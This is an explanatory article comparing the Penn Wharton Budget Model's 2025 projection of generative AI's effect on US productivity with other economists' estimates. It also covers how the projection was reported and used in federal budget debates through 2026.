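# The Penn Wharton Budget Model's AI growth projection: its reception and how it compares with other estimates

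## Estimates before Penn Wharton's, 2023 to mid-2025

In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model (PWBM) projected that generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. PWBM is a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that estimates how policies and economic changes affect the federal budget and the economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists thirteen earlier estimates, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The four most important for comparison with PWBM's are from the bank Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

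### What the figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises only when the same inputs produce more. If a bakery buys a second oven and its staff go from baking 100 loaves an hour to 120, labour productivity rises by 20% but TFP rises by less, because some of the extra bread comes from the extra oven. If the staff instead reach 120 with the old oven by working in a better order, both measures rise by 20%.

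Over longer periods, TFP and labour productivity move together, though not one for one. A technology that raises TFP makes new equipment worth buying, and that equipment raises output per hour further. In the textbook growth model, with capital earning a third of national income, a 1% gain in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by 1.5%. The OECD's December 2024 estimates for the US have about the same ratio. Cunningham reports them as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity.

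A percentage point (pp) measures a change in a rate, so growth that rises from 2.0% to 2.2% a year is up 0.2pp. Goldman Sachs's headline number for the US is 1.5pp *a year*, while PWBM's is 1.5% *in total*. Over ten years, Goldman's number would make the economy about 15% larger than it would otherwise be, ten times PWBM's estimate.

AI could raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate permanently. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* An economy with an output of 100 that grows at this rate reaches 121.9 after ten years. If AI raises the level of output by 1.5% over that decade, output reaches 123.7 and growth then returns to 2%. After fifty years, the economy is still 1.5% larger than it would have been without AI. If AI instead adds 0.15pp to annual growth permanently, output after ten years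 is also 123.7, but after fifty years the economy is 7.6% larger. The main figures from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel are for gains spread over a decade or two and do not imply permanently faster growth. Forecasters who expect explosive growth are predicting a much higher growth rate, usually put at 20 to 30% a year or more.

### From exposed tasks to a growth rate

Goldman Sachs published first, in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues started from O*NET, a US database that breaks more than 900 occupations down into work activities. They judged 13 of its 39 activities open to automation by AI, including getting information, scheduling and administrative work. O*NET also grades difficulty from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage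 anything up to a 4, such as reviewing a budget, but not harder work such as studying international tax law, which is a 6. They left out jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand. After weighting tasks by importance and difficulty, and occupations by employment, they found that AI could take over a quarter of current work in the US. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction.

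Economists call this share exposure. To convert it into a gain in output, Hatzius and colleagues sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could do. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work (7% of US employment) and help workers where it could do 10 to 49% (63%). They counted the remaining 30% as unaffected. They then added up the labour saved in the replaced jobs, the higher productivity of people who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers once they find new and slightly less productive work. They based the productivity gain for people who keep their jobs on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where output per worker typically grew 2 to 3pp a year faster. In total, they estimated that AI would add just under 1.5pp a year to labour productivity growth for ten years.

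Those ten years begin when about half of businesses use the technology, not in 2023. With the electric motor and the personal computer, that point came some twenty years after the breakthrough. The result also depends heavily on its inputs. The boost falls to 0.3pp a year if AI can manage only tasks up to difficulty 2, and rises to 2.9pp if it can manage tasks up to difficulty 6. Spreading the gains over twenty years halves the baseline boost. The firm studies are probably the weakest input, since firms that adopt a technology early may well have been better run already, and Hatzius and colleagues say the results are hard to apply to generative AI.

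They put the eventual global gain at 7% of annual GDP, or almost $7 trillion. They do not show how this fits with their figure of 1.4pp a year for global productivity growth, which comes to about 15% over ten years. They considered these estimates too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* followed in June 2023. It also counted from the bottom up, covering more than 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations, but it built slow adoption into the model. Its scenarios allow time for firms to turn a capability into a working product, for the product to become cheaper than labour in each country, and for its use to spread. In these scenarios, half of today's work activities are automated at some point between 2030 and 2060, and generative AI alone adds 0.1 to 0.6pp a year to global productivity growth through 2040. Generative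 AI and all other automation technologies together add 0.5 to 3.4pp a year. Both ranges assume that people whose work changes move to activities at least as productive as their work in 2022.

These numbers are not directly comparable with TFP gains. They measure output per hour, which includes the contribution of any extra capital, so they are higher for the same technology. They also depend on what happens to displaced workers. A firm that does the same work with fewer people has raised its labour productivity, but the economy produces more only if those people produce something elsewhere. The periods differ too, since Goldman Sachs's decade starts at half adoption, McKinsey's period runs from 2023 to 2040, and the 2024 TFP estimates cover the decade starting that year.

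### The task-based formula

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated as a working paper in April 2024, arrived at a far lower figure. Acemoglu begins from Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. When costs fall in one part of the economy, TFP for the whole rises by that part's share of GDP times the size of the fall. If haircuts make up 1% of GDP and become 10% cheaper to provide, TFP rises by 0.1%. For AI, the relevant part of the economy is the set of tasks in which firms put it to use:

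TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Each of these terms splits in two. A task counts as affected if AI can do it or speed it up (exposure) and if using AI there pays (the profitable share). The cost saving is the saving on labour, scaled down by labour's share of income from the exposed tasks, because AI cuts the wage bill while buildings and machines cost what they did before. Hence:

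TFP gain = exposure × profitable share × labour cost savings × labour's share

Acemoglu took the inputs from other studies. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) put exposure to language models at 19.9%. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) calculated that, for computer vision, US firms would find automation worth its cost in 23% of exposed tasks. The labour saving of 27% is the average from two studies, one that found a 14% productivity gain among customer service staff and one that found a 40% gain among analysts. Labour's share is 53.5%. AI therefore affects 4.6% of the economy (19.9% × 23%) and makes that part 14.4% cheaper (27% × 53.5%). Multiplying the two gives 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07pp a year. The working paper had 0.71% because it set labour's share at 57%.

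Acemoglu's estimate is for total factor productivity (TFP). He expects some investment to follow, and MIT puts the resulting rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. That range includes PWBM's 1.5%, although the TFP estimate is less than half of PWBM's figure.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments behind the 27% dealt with what the paper calls easy-to-learn tasks. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh explains that in such tasks the action leads directly to the outcome and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough meets neither condition, because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and a wrong one may not show for months. Acemoglu expects smaller savings, at least at first, as AI spreads to these harder tasks, and allowing for this brings the ten-year gain below 0.53%. According to the paper, gains are also limited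 because large companies do most of the investing in AI while many of the suitable tasks are in small and medium-sized ones, and because reorganising a firm around a new tool costs money.

The argument about hard tasks is reasonable, but the size of the deduction for them is a guess about tools that did not yet exist. The 23% figure is easier to criticize, because it reflects what was profitable at early 2020s prices for a different branch of AI, and Acemoglu applies it to a whole decade. Walsh reports that Acemoglu sees only two changes that would considerably alter the result: a larger share of affected tasks, and AI that makes its own discoveries, such as new drugs or materials.

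### The same formula with other inputs

Two months after Acemoglu's working paper, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied the same formula in *AI and Growth*, examining the inputs one at a time, and got a gain ten times as large.

Aghion and Bunel found estimates of exposure between 18.5% and 68%. They chose 60%, from a study that looks at the abilities a job requires instead of its separate tasks. That figure is a share of tasks, and they assumed that the share of GDP is similar. For the profitable share, they returned to Svanberg and colleagues, who had also modelled what happens as AI gets cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the rate Aghion and Bunel took from the recent record, the share of tasks worth automating rises from 23% to about 50% within ten years. If costs halve every year, it reaches 80%. For labour savings, they restored an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8%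 faster, which Acemoglu had dropped because he considered its task too narrowly defined. They also replaced the customer service figure of 14%, from the first month after the tool's arrival, with the 25% recorded some months later. These changes bring the average saving to 40%. They left labour's share at 57%.

Multiplying 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68pp a year. Using the lowest value for every input, then the highest, gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24pp a year, so Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of that range.

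The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the inputs side by side and lets readers change them. In November 2026, the page also included three scenarios that Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues had published that year. Those scenarios run only to 2030.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
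|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labour cost savings | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07pp | 0.68pp | 0.12pp | 0.51pp | 2.10pp |

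The definitions in the last three columns differ a little. Korinek and colleagues express savings as a fall in the logarithm of unit cost, so 0.30 means 35% more output for the same money. Their second row gives the share of cases in which firms have actually adopted AI.

Between the first two columns, exposure differs by a factor of 3, the profitable share by 2.2 and labour savings by 1.5, while labour's share barely differs. These factors are multiplied together, so their ratios determine the gap, and exposure and profitability account for about four fifths of the tenfold difference. The experiments on how much faster people work with AI get most of the attention but matter less. Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on profitability, because fixing the profitable share at 23% implies that ten years of cheaper computing would not raise it. They are less convincing on exposure, because their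 broad definition includes many tasks that AI helps with only slightly, and they apply to all of them a 40% saving measured on tasks that suit AI well.

Their second method uses the growth gains from past technological waves instead of task-level estimates. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, as factories electrified, a difference of 1.3pp. US labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, during the digital wave, a difference of 0.8pp. If AI has a similar effect to either, annual labour productivity growth would be 0.8 to 1.3pp higher for a decade and then fall back, as it did after both earlier waves. The first method's estimate of 0.68pp is for TFP. Multiplying it by 1.5 to convert it to labour productivity gives about 1pp, which is within the second method's range.

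The parallel with earlier technologies is loose in both size and timing. Hatzius and colleagues estimated from US data that the electric motor and the personal computer both gave a boost of around 1.5pp a year, nearly double what Aghion and Bunel find for the digital wave. Electricity took some thirty years to show up in productivity because factories had been built around a single central drive shaft, and owners had to rearrange them before each machine could have its own motor. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which leads to the present, but counting from the release of ChatGPT would lead to the 2050s.

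They also leave out two opposing factors. AI may speed up research, which would raise the growth rate as well as the level of output. But a few large firms control the data and computing power AI needs, which could keep out newcomers who would otherwise spread the gains.

### Goldman Sachs's reply, and its position in 2026

Goldman Sachs's economists responded to Acemoglu in a 2024 note, restating their baseline as a 15% cumulative rise in US labour productivity and GDP. They traced over 80% of the disagreement to two assumptions. First, they assumed AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. Second, Acemoglu left out what displaced workers go on to do and the new tasks that a technology creates. The rest came from smaller differences over cost savings and the output of workers who stay in their jobs.

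Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% with 25% and keeping his other inputs gives a TFP gain of 3.6%, or perhaps 5.4% in labour productivity, so the difference in scope alone does not bring the estimate close to 15%. The bank's estimate therefore depends heavily on reallocation, which it supports with historical evidence. Hatzius and colleagues cite census research by David Autor and coauthors, which found that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also reproduce a finding by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them, so the historical support for reallocation depends on the period chosen.

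Goldman Sachs's economists were "quite sympathetic" to the view that automating many exposed tasks does not pay today and may not within ten years, and they acknowledged that the gains could arrive later than people commonly think. Acemoglu's estimate covers a fixed decade, while theirs covers whichever decade follows wide adoption, so both could be right. The bank's dated forecasts are lower than its undated estimate. It expects AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and to raise growth by 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

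Goldman Sachs has kept its main assumptions since. In January 2026 it repeated that AI could eventually automate tasks making up about a quarter of US work hours and displace 6 to 7% of jobs, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2026), a think tank. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the bank still saw no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The ten years covered by the 1.5pp estimate have not started, so these findings don't count against it, and nobody can test it yet. By September, in *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), Goldman Sachs was describing AI as a shift that will take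 several decades. McKinsey's report was still online that month with its 2023 ranges unchanged.

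## The Penn Wharton projection of September 2025

PWBM published Alexander Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* on 8 September 2025. Arnon estimates that generative AI will make US TFP and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 than without it, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. He uses Acemoglu's task-based formula, but his estimate of the share of the economy exposed to AI is about twice Acemoglu's. He also adds a timetable for how quickly firms adopt the technology.

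AI's contribution to annual TFP growth starts at 0.01pp in 2025 and rises to 0.09pp in 2027 and 0.18pp in 2030. It peaks at just under 0.2pp in 2032, falls to about 0.1pp by the end of the 2030s and eventually settles a little below 0.04pp. The yearly figures from 2025 to 2035 add up to 1.54%, which rounds to the headline 1.5%.

The brief gives the same percentages for total factor productivity (TFP) and for GDP. In the textbook growth model, the investment that follows a 1.5% rise in TFP would eventually bring the GDP gain to about 2.25%. Arnon's method does not include that investment, so the GDP figure is probably too low even if the TFP figure is right.

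### Why the boost fades

AI raises growth only while firms are finding new uses for it or the tools are improving. Staff who work 10% faster with AI keep that gain in later years, but the gain adds nothing further to growth. Arnon expects new adoption to slow in the 2030s, as fewer profitable uses remain.

The lasting 0.04pp comes from a change in the mix of industries. Those most exposed to AI, such as software development and professional services, already have faster TFP growth than the rest, and Arnon expects AI to make them a larger part of the economy. If half of an economy has TFP growth of 2% a year and the other half 1%, the average is 1.5%. If the faster half expands to 54% of the economy, the average rises to 1.54%, although neither half is improving any faster.

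This hardly affects the 2035 figure but matters for the later ones. PWBM's yearly data add up to a gain of about 2.5% by 2045. The other 1.2 points of the 3.7% build up over the following thirty years, when adoption is almost complete and the change in mix supplies most of the extra growth.

The mix could also shift the other way. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices tend to fall, and if customers don't buy much more from it, its share of spending shrinks. Industries with slower productivity growth then count for more in the average, which economists call the Baumol effect. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 US industries, puts the total at up to 0.9pp a year, and considers this effect as a possible limit on growth. Arnon's lasting gain would appear only if customers bought a good deal more software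 and professional services as prices fell.

### The inputs and the adoption curve

Arnon estimates that 40% of labour income comes from work that AI could automate, and assumes that the same share of GDP is exposed. Exposure is highest in office and administrative jobs (75.5% of tasks), business and finance (68.4%) and computing (62.6%). It is 8.9% in construction and 2.6% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. Exposure generally rises with pay up to around the 80th to 90th percentiles, where AI could do about half the work, then falls sharply among the best paid, who include executives, athletes and medical specialists.

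Arnon uses the same 23% as Acemoglu for the profitable share, so AI would affect just under 10% of GDP (40% × 23%). He expects this to reach about 15% over two decades because exposed industries grow faster than others and more tasks become worth automating. This is not quite consistent with the brief's description of 23% as the share that firms will "eventually" automate. If exposure stayed at 40%, affecting 15% of GDP would require a profitable share of 37.5%.

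Labour cost savings start at 25%, the rough average of seven studies, and rise to 40% over the coming decades.

The last input is the adoption rate, the share of profitable uses that firms have adopted by a given year. To project it, Arnon lined up four earlier technologies by the number of years since their first mass-market product: the IBM PC (1981), the Netscape browser (1995), Amazon's cloud storage (2006) and the iPhone (2007). Three years after the IBM PC's release, 24.6% of US workers used a computer at work, compared with 26.4% who used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. Workplace use of the earlier technologies typically reached 40 to 50% by the end of the first decade and then grew more slowly. Arnon derived a common curve from these technologies and extended it to 35 years. On this curve, firms will have built generative AI almost fully into production within about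 fifteen years.

The four series measure slightly different things. The PC and internet series count workers, the cloud computing series counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it, and the smartphone series counts a whole industry once 2% of its job adverts mention smartphones. A larger problem is that someone who rarely opens ChatGPT at work may count as a user, while the formula requires the share of profitable tasks in which firms use AI. Arnon makes some allowance for a slow start, putting the effect in 2025 at only 0.01pp because most businesses had yet to deploy the tools and gain experience with them.

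Arnon also offers employment figures as suggestive evidence that adoption is already affecting the labour market. From 2021 to 2024, employment grew by 9.9% in jobs with no potential for automation and by 6.5% in jobs where AI could do 90 to 99% of the work. However, in PWBM's data more than a third of that gap had opened by 2022, before firms could have made much use of ChatGPT.

### Why exposure is twice Acemoglu's

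Arnon and Acemoglu use the same underlying research. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated more than 19,000 job tasks from O*NET by whether language models could speed them up. The 2024 version of their study also sorts tasks into five categories, according to how much of each task AI could do to a high standard. Arnon and Acemoglu give these categories different weights:

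| Part of the task AI could do | Share of US employment | Acemoglu's weight | PWBM's weight | PWBM's wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 50% | 28.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 to 90% | 15.4% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90 to 99% | 25.5% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All | 1.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Resulting share of GDP exposed** | | **20%** | **40%** | **48%** |

Eloundou and colleagues also gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, to make comparisons with other measures easier. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages of work, so a score of 0.5 would mean that AI could do exactly half of a task. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, which excluded the whole middle category. Arnon instead used 70%, the midpoint of that category's original definition of 50 to 90%.

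Weighting the categories by employment alone gives an exposure of 20% with Acemoglu's weights and 36% with PWBM's. The middle category accounts for about two thirds of that difference, and the higher weight on tasks in the 90 to 99% category for the rest. (PWBM's 40% is higher than 36% because exposed jobs pay more than average.)

Arnon's reading is closer to what the categories mean. It also does not depend much on the choice of midpoints, since using the original scores as weights for all five categories gives 38%. Acemoglu's stricter line is still defensible, because when AI does 70% of a task, a person has to check its work and finish the job, and the checking may use up much of the time saved.

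Arnon's one sensitivity test also gives some weight to tasks that AI could do less than half of. This raises exposure from 40% to 48% and the TFP gain by 2075 from 3.7% to 4.4%. Both rise by about a fifth, as expected from a formula that multiplies its inputs.

### Working through the formula

The appendix lists labour's share of income from exposed tasks among the inputs but gives no value for it. The calculations below use 57%, the figure in the working paper by Acemoglu that Arnon follows. They also assume that firms use AI wherever it is profitable.

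Starting inputs: 40% × 23% × 25% × 57% = 1.3%

Later inputs: 15% × 40% × 57% = 3.4%

The second line has one term fewer because the 15% already combines exposure and the profitable share.

With the starting inputs, even full adoption would produce a gain of only 1.3%. The 1.5% for 2035 therefore depends on better tools and a larger number of profitable uses. If affected GDP and labour savings are both halfway to their later values by then, the formula gives 2.2% at full adoption, and an adoption rate of about two thirds lowers that to 1.5%.

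Doubling only the exposure in Acemoglu's working paper raises the gain from 0.71% to 1.4%, which is already close to PWBM's figure. Arnon's other two changes, improving inputs and gradual adoption, nearly cancel each other out by 2035.

Aghion and Bunel also used a labour share of 57%, so only three inputs separate their estimate from PWBM's. Replacing PWBM's starting values with theirs, one at a time, gives the following:

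| Inputs | Exposure | Profitable share | Labour cost savings | TFP gain at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWBM's starting values | 40% | 23% | 25% | 1.3% |
| With Aghion and Bunel's exposure | 60% | 23% | 25% | 2.0% |
| With their profitable share | 40% | 50% | 25% | 2.9% |
| With their labour savings | 40% | 23% | 40% | 2.1% |
| With all three | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The profitable share alone more than doubles the gain, while exposure and labour savings each raise it by 50 to 60%. In proportional terms, the profitable share accounts for almost half of the gap between 1.3% and 6.8%, and the other two account for about a quarter each.

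The gap narrows if PWBM's later values replace its starting ones. Both estimates then use labour savings of 40% and differ only in the share of GDP that AI affects, which is 15% for PWBM and 30% (60% × 50%) for Aghion and Bunel. Aghion and Bunel's gain of 6.8% is then twice PWBM's 3.4%. In the first decade, however, it is more than four times PWBM's 1.5%, because Aghion and Bunel have no adoption curve and count the full gain within ten years, whereas PWBM spreads adoption and improvement over several decades. Slightly more than half of the proportional difference in 2035 therefore comes from the timing of the gains, and the rest from how much of the economy AI affects.

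Arnon has the better case on timing. None of the workplace technologies in the comparison came close to full use within ten years, and generative AI has started only a little faster than they did. The projection is weaker on how much of the economy AI will affect, because it depends on the 23% figure.

### Where the 23% comes from

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that workers do largely by eye, such as inspecting products for defects, and asked people familiar with the work how accurate a replacement system would have to be. They then compared the cost of building and running such a system over five years with the cost of the labour it would replace.

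"Beyond AI Exposure" opens with the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. Automating those checks would save around $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system costs. The paper's main estimate assumes that each system costs $1.765 million to set up and about $243,000 a year to maintain, figures taken from a case study of a forecasting project. At those prices, firms would find automation worthwhile for 23% of the wages they pay for vision tasks. Acemoglu and Arnon apply that estimate to all exposed work, but vision tasks are a very small part of that work and account for only 1.6% of US pay.

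Changing any single cost assumption brings the share to at most 33%. If data and computing were free and firms paid only for a small engineering team, the share would be 49%. If a single system could do each task for every firm in the country, it would be 88%. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that also allows AI to do part of a task, found an even wider spread. Automation is cost-effective for about 11% of vision-task pay when each firm needs its own system, 96.7% when firms in the same industry group share one, and 99.6% when the whole economy does.

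Firms mostly rent generative AI. A bakery can subscribe to a chatbot for help with supplier emails, sharing it with millions of other users and without paying to develop it. Svanberg and colleagues note that language models carry over between settings much better than vision models do, and that firms often have plenty of text for adapting them. The estimates for shared systems therefore seem more relevant to general office work than the 23%.

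They also give reasons why sharing has limits. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, and no outside supplier would have had the data for that. Language models likewise need a firm's own product information for some tasks. Signing up many separate firms takes salespeople and time, and companies resist change. These last obstacles slow adoption but don't make a task unprofitable, and Arnon's adoption curve already allows for slow adoption. Using 23% as well probably counts some of the same delay twice.

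If Arnon's other starting inputs were unchanged, a profitable share of 49% would give a TFP gain of 2.8% at full adoption, 88% would give 5.0%, and the 11% that Li and colleagues found for systems built by single firms would give 0.6%. The brief's sensitivity test varies exposure by a fifth, but the plausible range for the profitable share is several times wider.

### Evidence from early tools

The exposure ratings date from the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Eloundou and colleagues' main rubric describes a model that reads and writes only text, takes in about 2,000 words at a time and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it. The raters considered longer documents, web search and images separately, as things that additional software might handle. Current models can handle all three, so new ratings would probably be higher. In Arnon's projection, exposure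 rises only because exposed industries grow, not because AI becomes able to do more tasks.

The ratings are also noisy. An early version of GPT-4 produced some of them, and its answers changed with the wording of the instructions. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. Humans and GPT-4 agreed in 81% of cases on whether a model alone could halve the time a task takes, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. Both answered "no" for most tasks, which raises the agreement rate.

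The figure for labour savings is also dated. The seven studies behind the 25% include experiments with ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and they measure different things. Most measure how much faster people work, but one found that help with writing a CV made job applicants 8% more likely to be hired, which is not a cost saving. Some of the results also overstate savings when treated as cost cuts. If developers complete 26% more tasks in the same time, for example, the labour cost of each task falls by only 21%. Arnon allows for better tools by raising savings to 40%, but cites no study or trend for that number.

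Data from newer tools suggest larger gains. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the AI company Anthropic applied the task-based framework to records of how people use its model Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8pp a year. Even the lower end is more than three times PWBM's peak. But people presumably bring Claude the tasks it helps with most, so savings across all exposed work are likely to be smaller than those in these records.

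### What the projection leaves out

Arnon names three effects that the projection does not cover: changes in product quality, including possible declines; new products and new kinds of work; and AI's influence on innovation. The brief calls for "considerable caution" because there is so little data on AI's early effects, and Arnon plans to update the estimates as more arrives. PWBM is even more cautious about its "very preliminary" estimate that AI will reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years.

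New products and new work would probably add to the gain, since displaced workers would have something else to produce. Changes in quality could raise or lower it. If a firm answers customers' questions more cheaply but less accurately, the formula still counts the whole saving as a productivity gain. Innovation matters most for the later dates. If AI makes research more productive, growth could stay higher after adoption is complete, and 3.7% by 2075 would be much too low. Arnon acknowledges that the effect on innovation could also be negative, and then even the lasting 0.04pp might disappear.

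## How the projection was reported and used, September 2025 to December 2026

The University of Pennsylvania's business school presented the projection mainly as a study of jobs. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, opened its article with layoffs at Walmart, Amazon, Ford and other companies. Most of the findings it listed were about which occupations AI could affect. It also gave the 1.5% growth figure and PWBM's estimate that AI could cut federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years.

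The magazine did not mention the assumption that firms will automate only 23% of exposed work. It reported that 40% of the economy is exposed to AI and that the economy will gain 1.5%, but not that Arnon expects AI to affect just under 10% of GDP at first. It also omitted the effects that the projection leaves out. Arnon calls his employment figures suggestive, but the magazine wrote that the projections were "already beginning to show up in employment patterns".

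Kent Smetters, PWBM's faculty director, who directed the study, told the magazine that AI is "not electricity, it's not refrigeration". The projection does not show whether he is right, because Arnon left out new products and new kinds of work, and much of electricity's importance came from new products and redesigned factories.

Smetters was more careful in an interview on 18 September 2025 with the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. In *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he applies the 1.5% to "the type of AI that is very prevalent right now" and explains that 40% exposure does not mean AI will replace 40% of wages. Later accounts mostly left out the limit to current AI. That limit matters because the exposure ratings date from the time of GPT-4, but it is not quite accurate, since Arnon assumes that better tools will raise labour savings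 from 25% to 40%.

### The $400 billion

Smetters called PWBM's very preliminary deficit estimate for 2026 to 2035 a "first pass" in the Concord Coalition interview. He was much firmer about its implications, calling the idea that AI alone would solve the budget's problems "just completely wrong". In a Knowledge at Wharton podcast that autumn, he said people were "way over-estimating" AI's impact and referred listeners to PWBM's report for evidence that AI would not reduce deficits by much.

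A rough estimate is enough to support that conclusion, because $400 billion is less than 2% of the borrowing that the Congressional Budget Office projects for those ten years. If the savings grow in proportion to the productivity gain, even the 6.8% gain that Aghion and Bunel estimate would save only about $1.8 trillion, or about 8% of that borrowing. Smetters's point would therefore fail only if AI's effect were far larger than either estimate.

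In June 2026, Mitch Daniels, a former governor of Indiana, cited the 1.5% and the $400 billion in an opinion piece, *AI Won't Stave Off the Debt Disaster*, without mentioning that the $400 billion is preliminary (Daniels 2026). He adds that a bigger impact would mean a larger productivity surge than electricity or the internet brought. That is wrong if he means bigger than PWBM's figure, because even four times the boost PWBM projects for AI's best year would only match the 0.8pp a year that Aghion and Bunel attribute to the digital wave.

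The same month, the think tank Third Way used PWBM's growth path to produce its own budget estimate. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, Gaudette and Moller (2026) entered PWBM's yearly additions to TFP growth into a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) workbook of rules of thumb for how changes in the economy affect the budget. They estimated that AI would leave federal debt about $435 billion lower by 2035 and real GDP about 1.9% higher. The GDP gain is larger than PWBM's 1.5%, probably because CBO's rules include some of the investment that follows a rise in TFP, which Arnon's method leaves out.

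The two budget figures are close, but both start from PWBM's growth path, so neither confirms the other. Their closeness suggests only that PWBM converted growth into deficits in an ordinary way.

Gaudette and Moller also give two figures for the deficit in 2035. In the main text, it falls by 0.3pp of GDP, but in an endnote it falls by 0.1pp, from 5.8% to 5.7%. The larger figure fits their other results better. If GDP is 1.9% larger, a deficit that stays the same in dollars falls from 5.8% to 5.7% of GDP, before counting any savings.

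Arnon planned to update the projection as more data arrived, but PWBM appears to have published no revised estimate of either growth or the deficit by December 2026. In April 2026 the brief on its website still had the original numbers.

### CBO's assumption and the larger scenarios

CBO, which makes the official budget projections for Congress, began to include an effect from AI in early 2026. In January, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. Its ten-year outlook in February (CBO 2026) also assumed that AI would raise productivity growth. According to Gaudette and Moller, the assumption adds 0.1pp a year to TFP growth, and AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* gives the same figure for 2026 to 2036. Over ten years that adds up to about 1%, two thirds of the gain PWBM projects. CBO appears not to have revised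 the assumption since.

Even with this help, CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan described the small AI boost as a blow to the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates, which relied on AI making the economy more productive. The administration expects the economy to grow 3.0% a year, while CBO expects 1.8%. At its peak, the boost PWBM projects would make up about a sixth of that difference.

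CBO's assumption also affects how others can use PWBM's number. Gaudette and Moller measured their $435 billion against a projection without AI, so subtracting that amount from CBO's 2026 debt projection, which already includes some growth from AI, counts part of the gain twice.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticized CBO for including any AI gain this early. A Chinese digest of his study, 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), reports that each 0.1pp of labour productivity growth changes ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. It also warns of up to $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing if the recent rise in productivity growth proves temporary. Most of that sum has little to do with CBO's AI assumption, because by Luck's rule removing 0.1pp of growth would add only about $300 billion to deficits.

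The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, calculated how a much larger AI boom would affect the budget, using forecasts from a survey of economists and AI specialists. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the Lab modelled productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Gaudette and Moller report that this would lower the 2035 deficit by 1.6% of GDP, or by 0.8% once the model includes people leaving the labour force and government spending on displaced workers.

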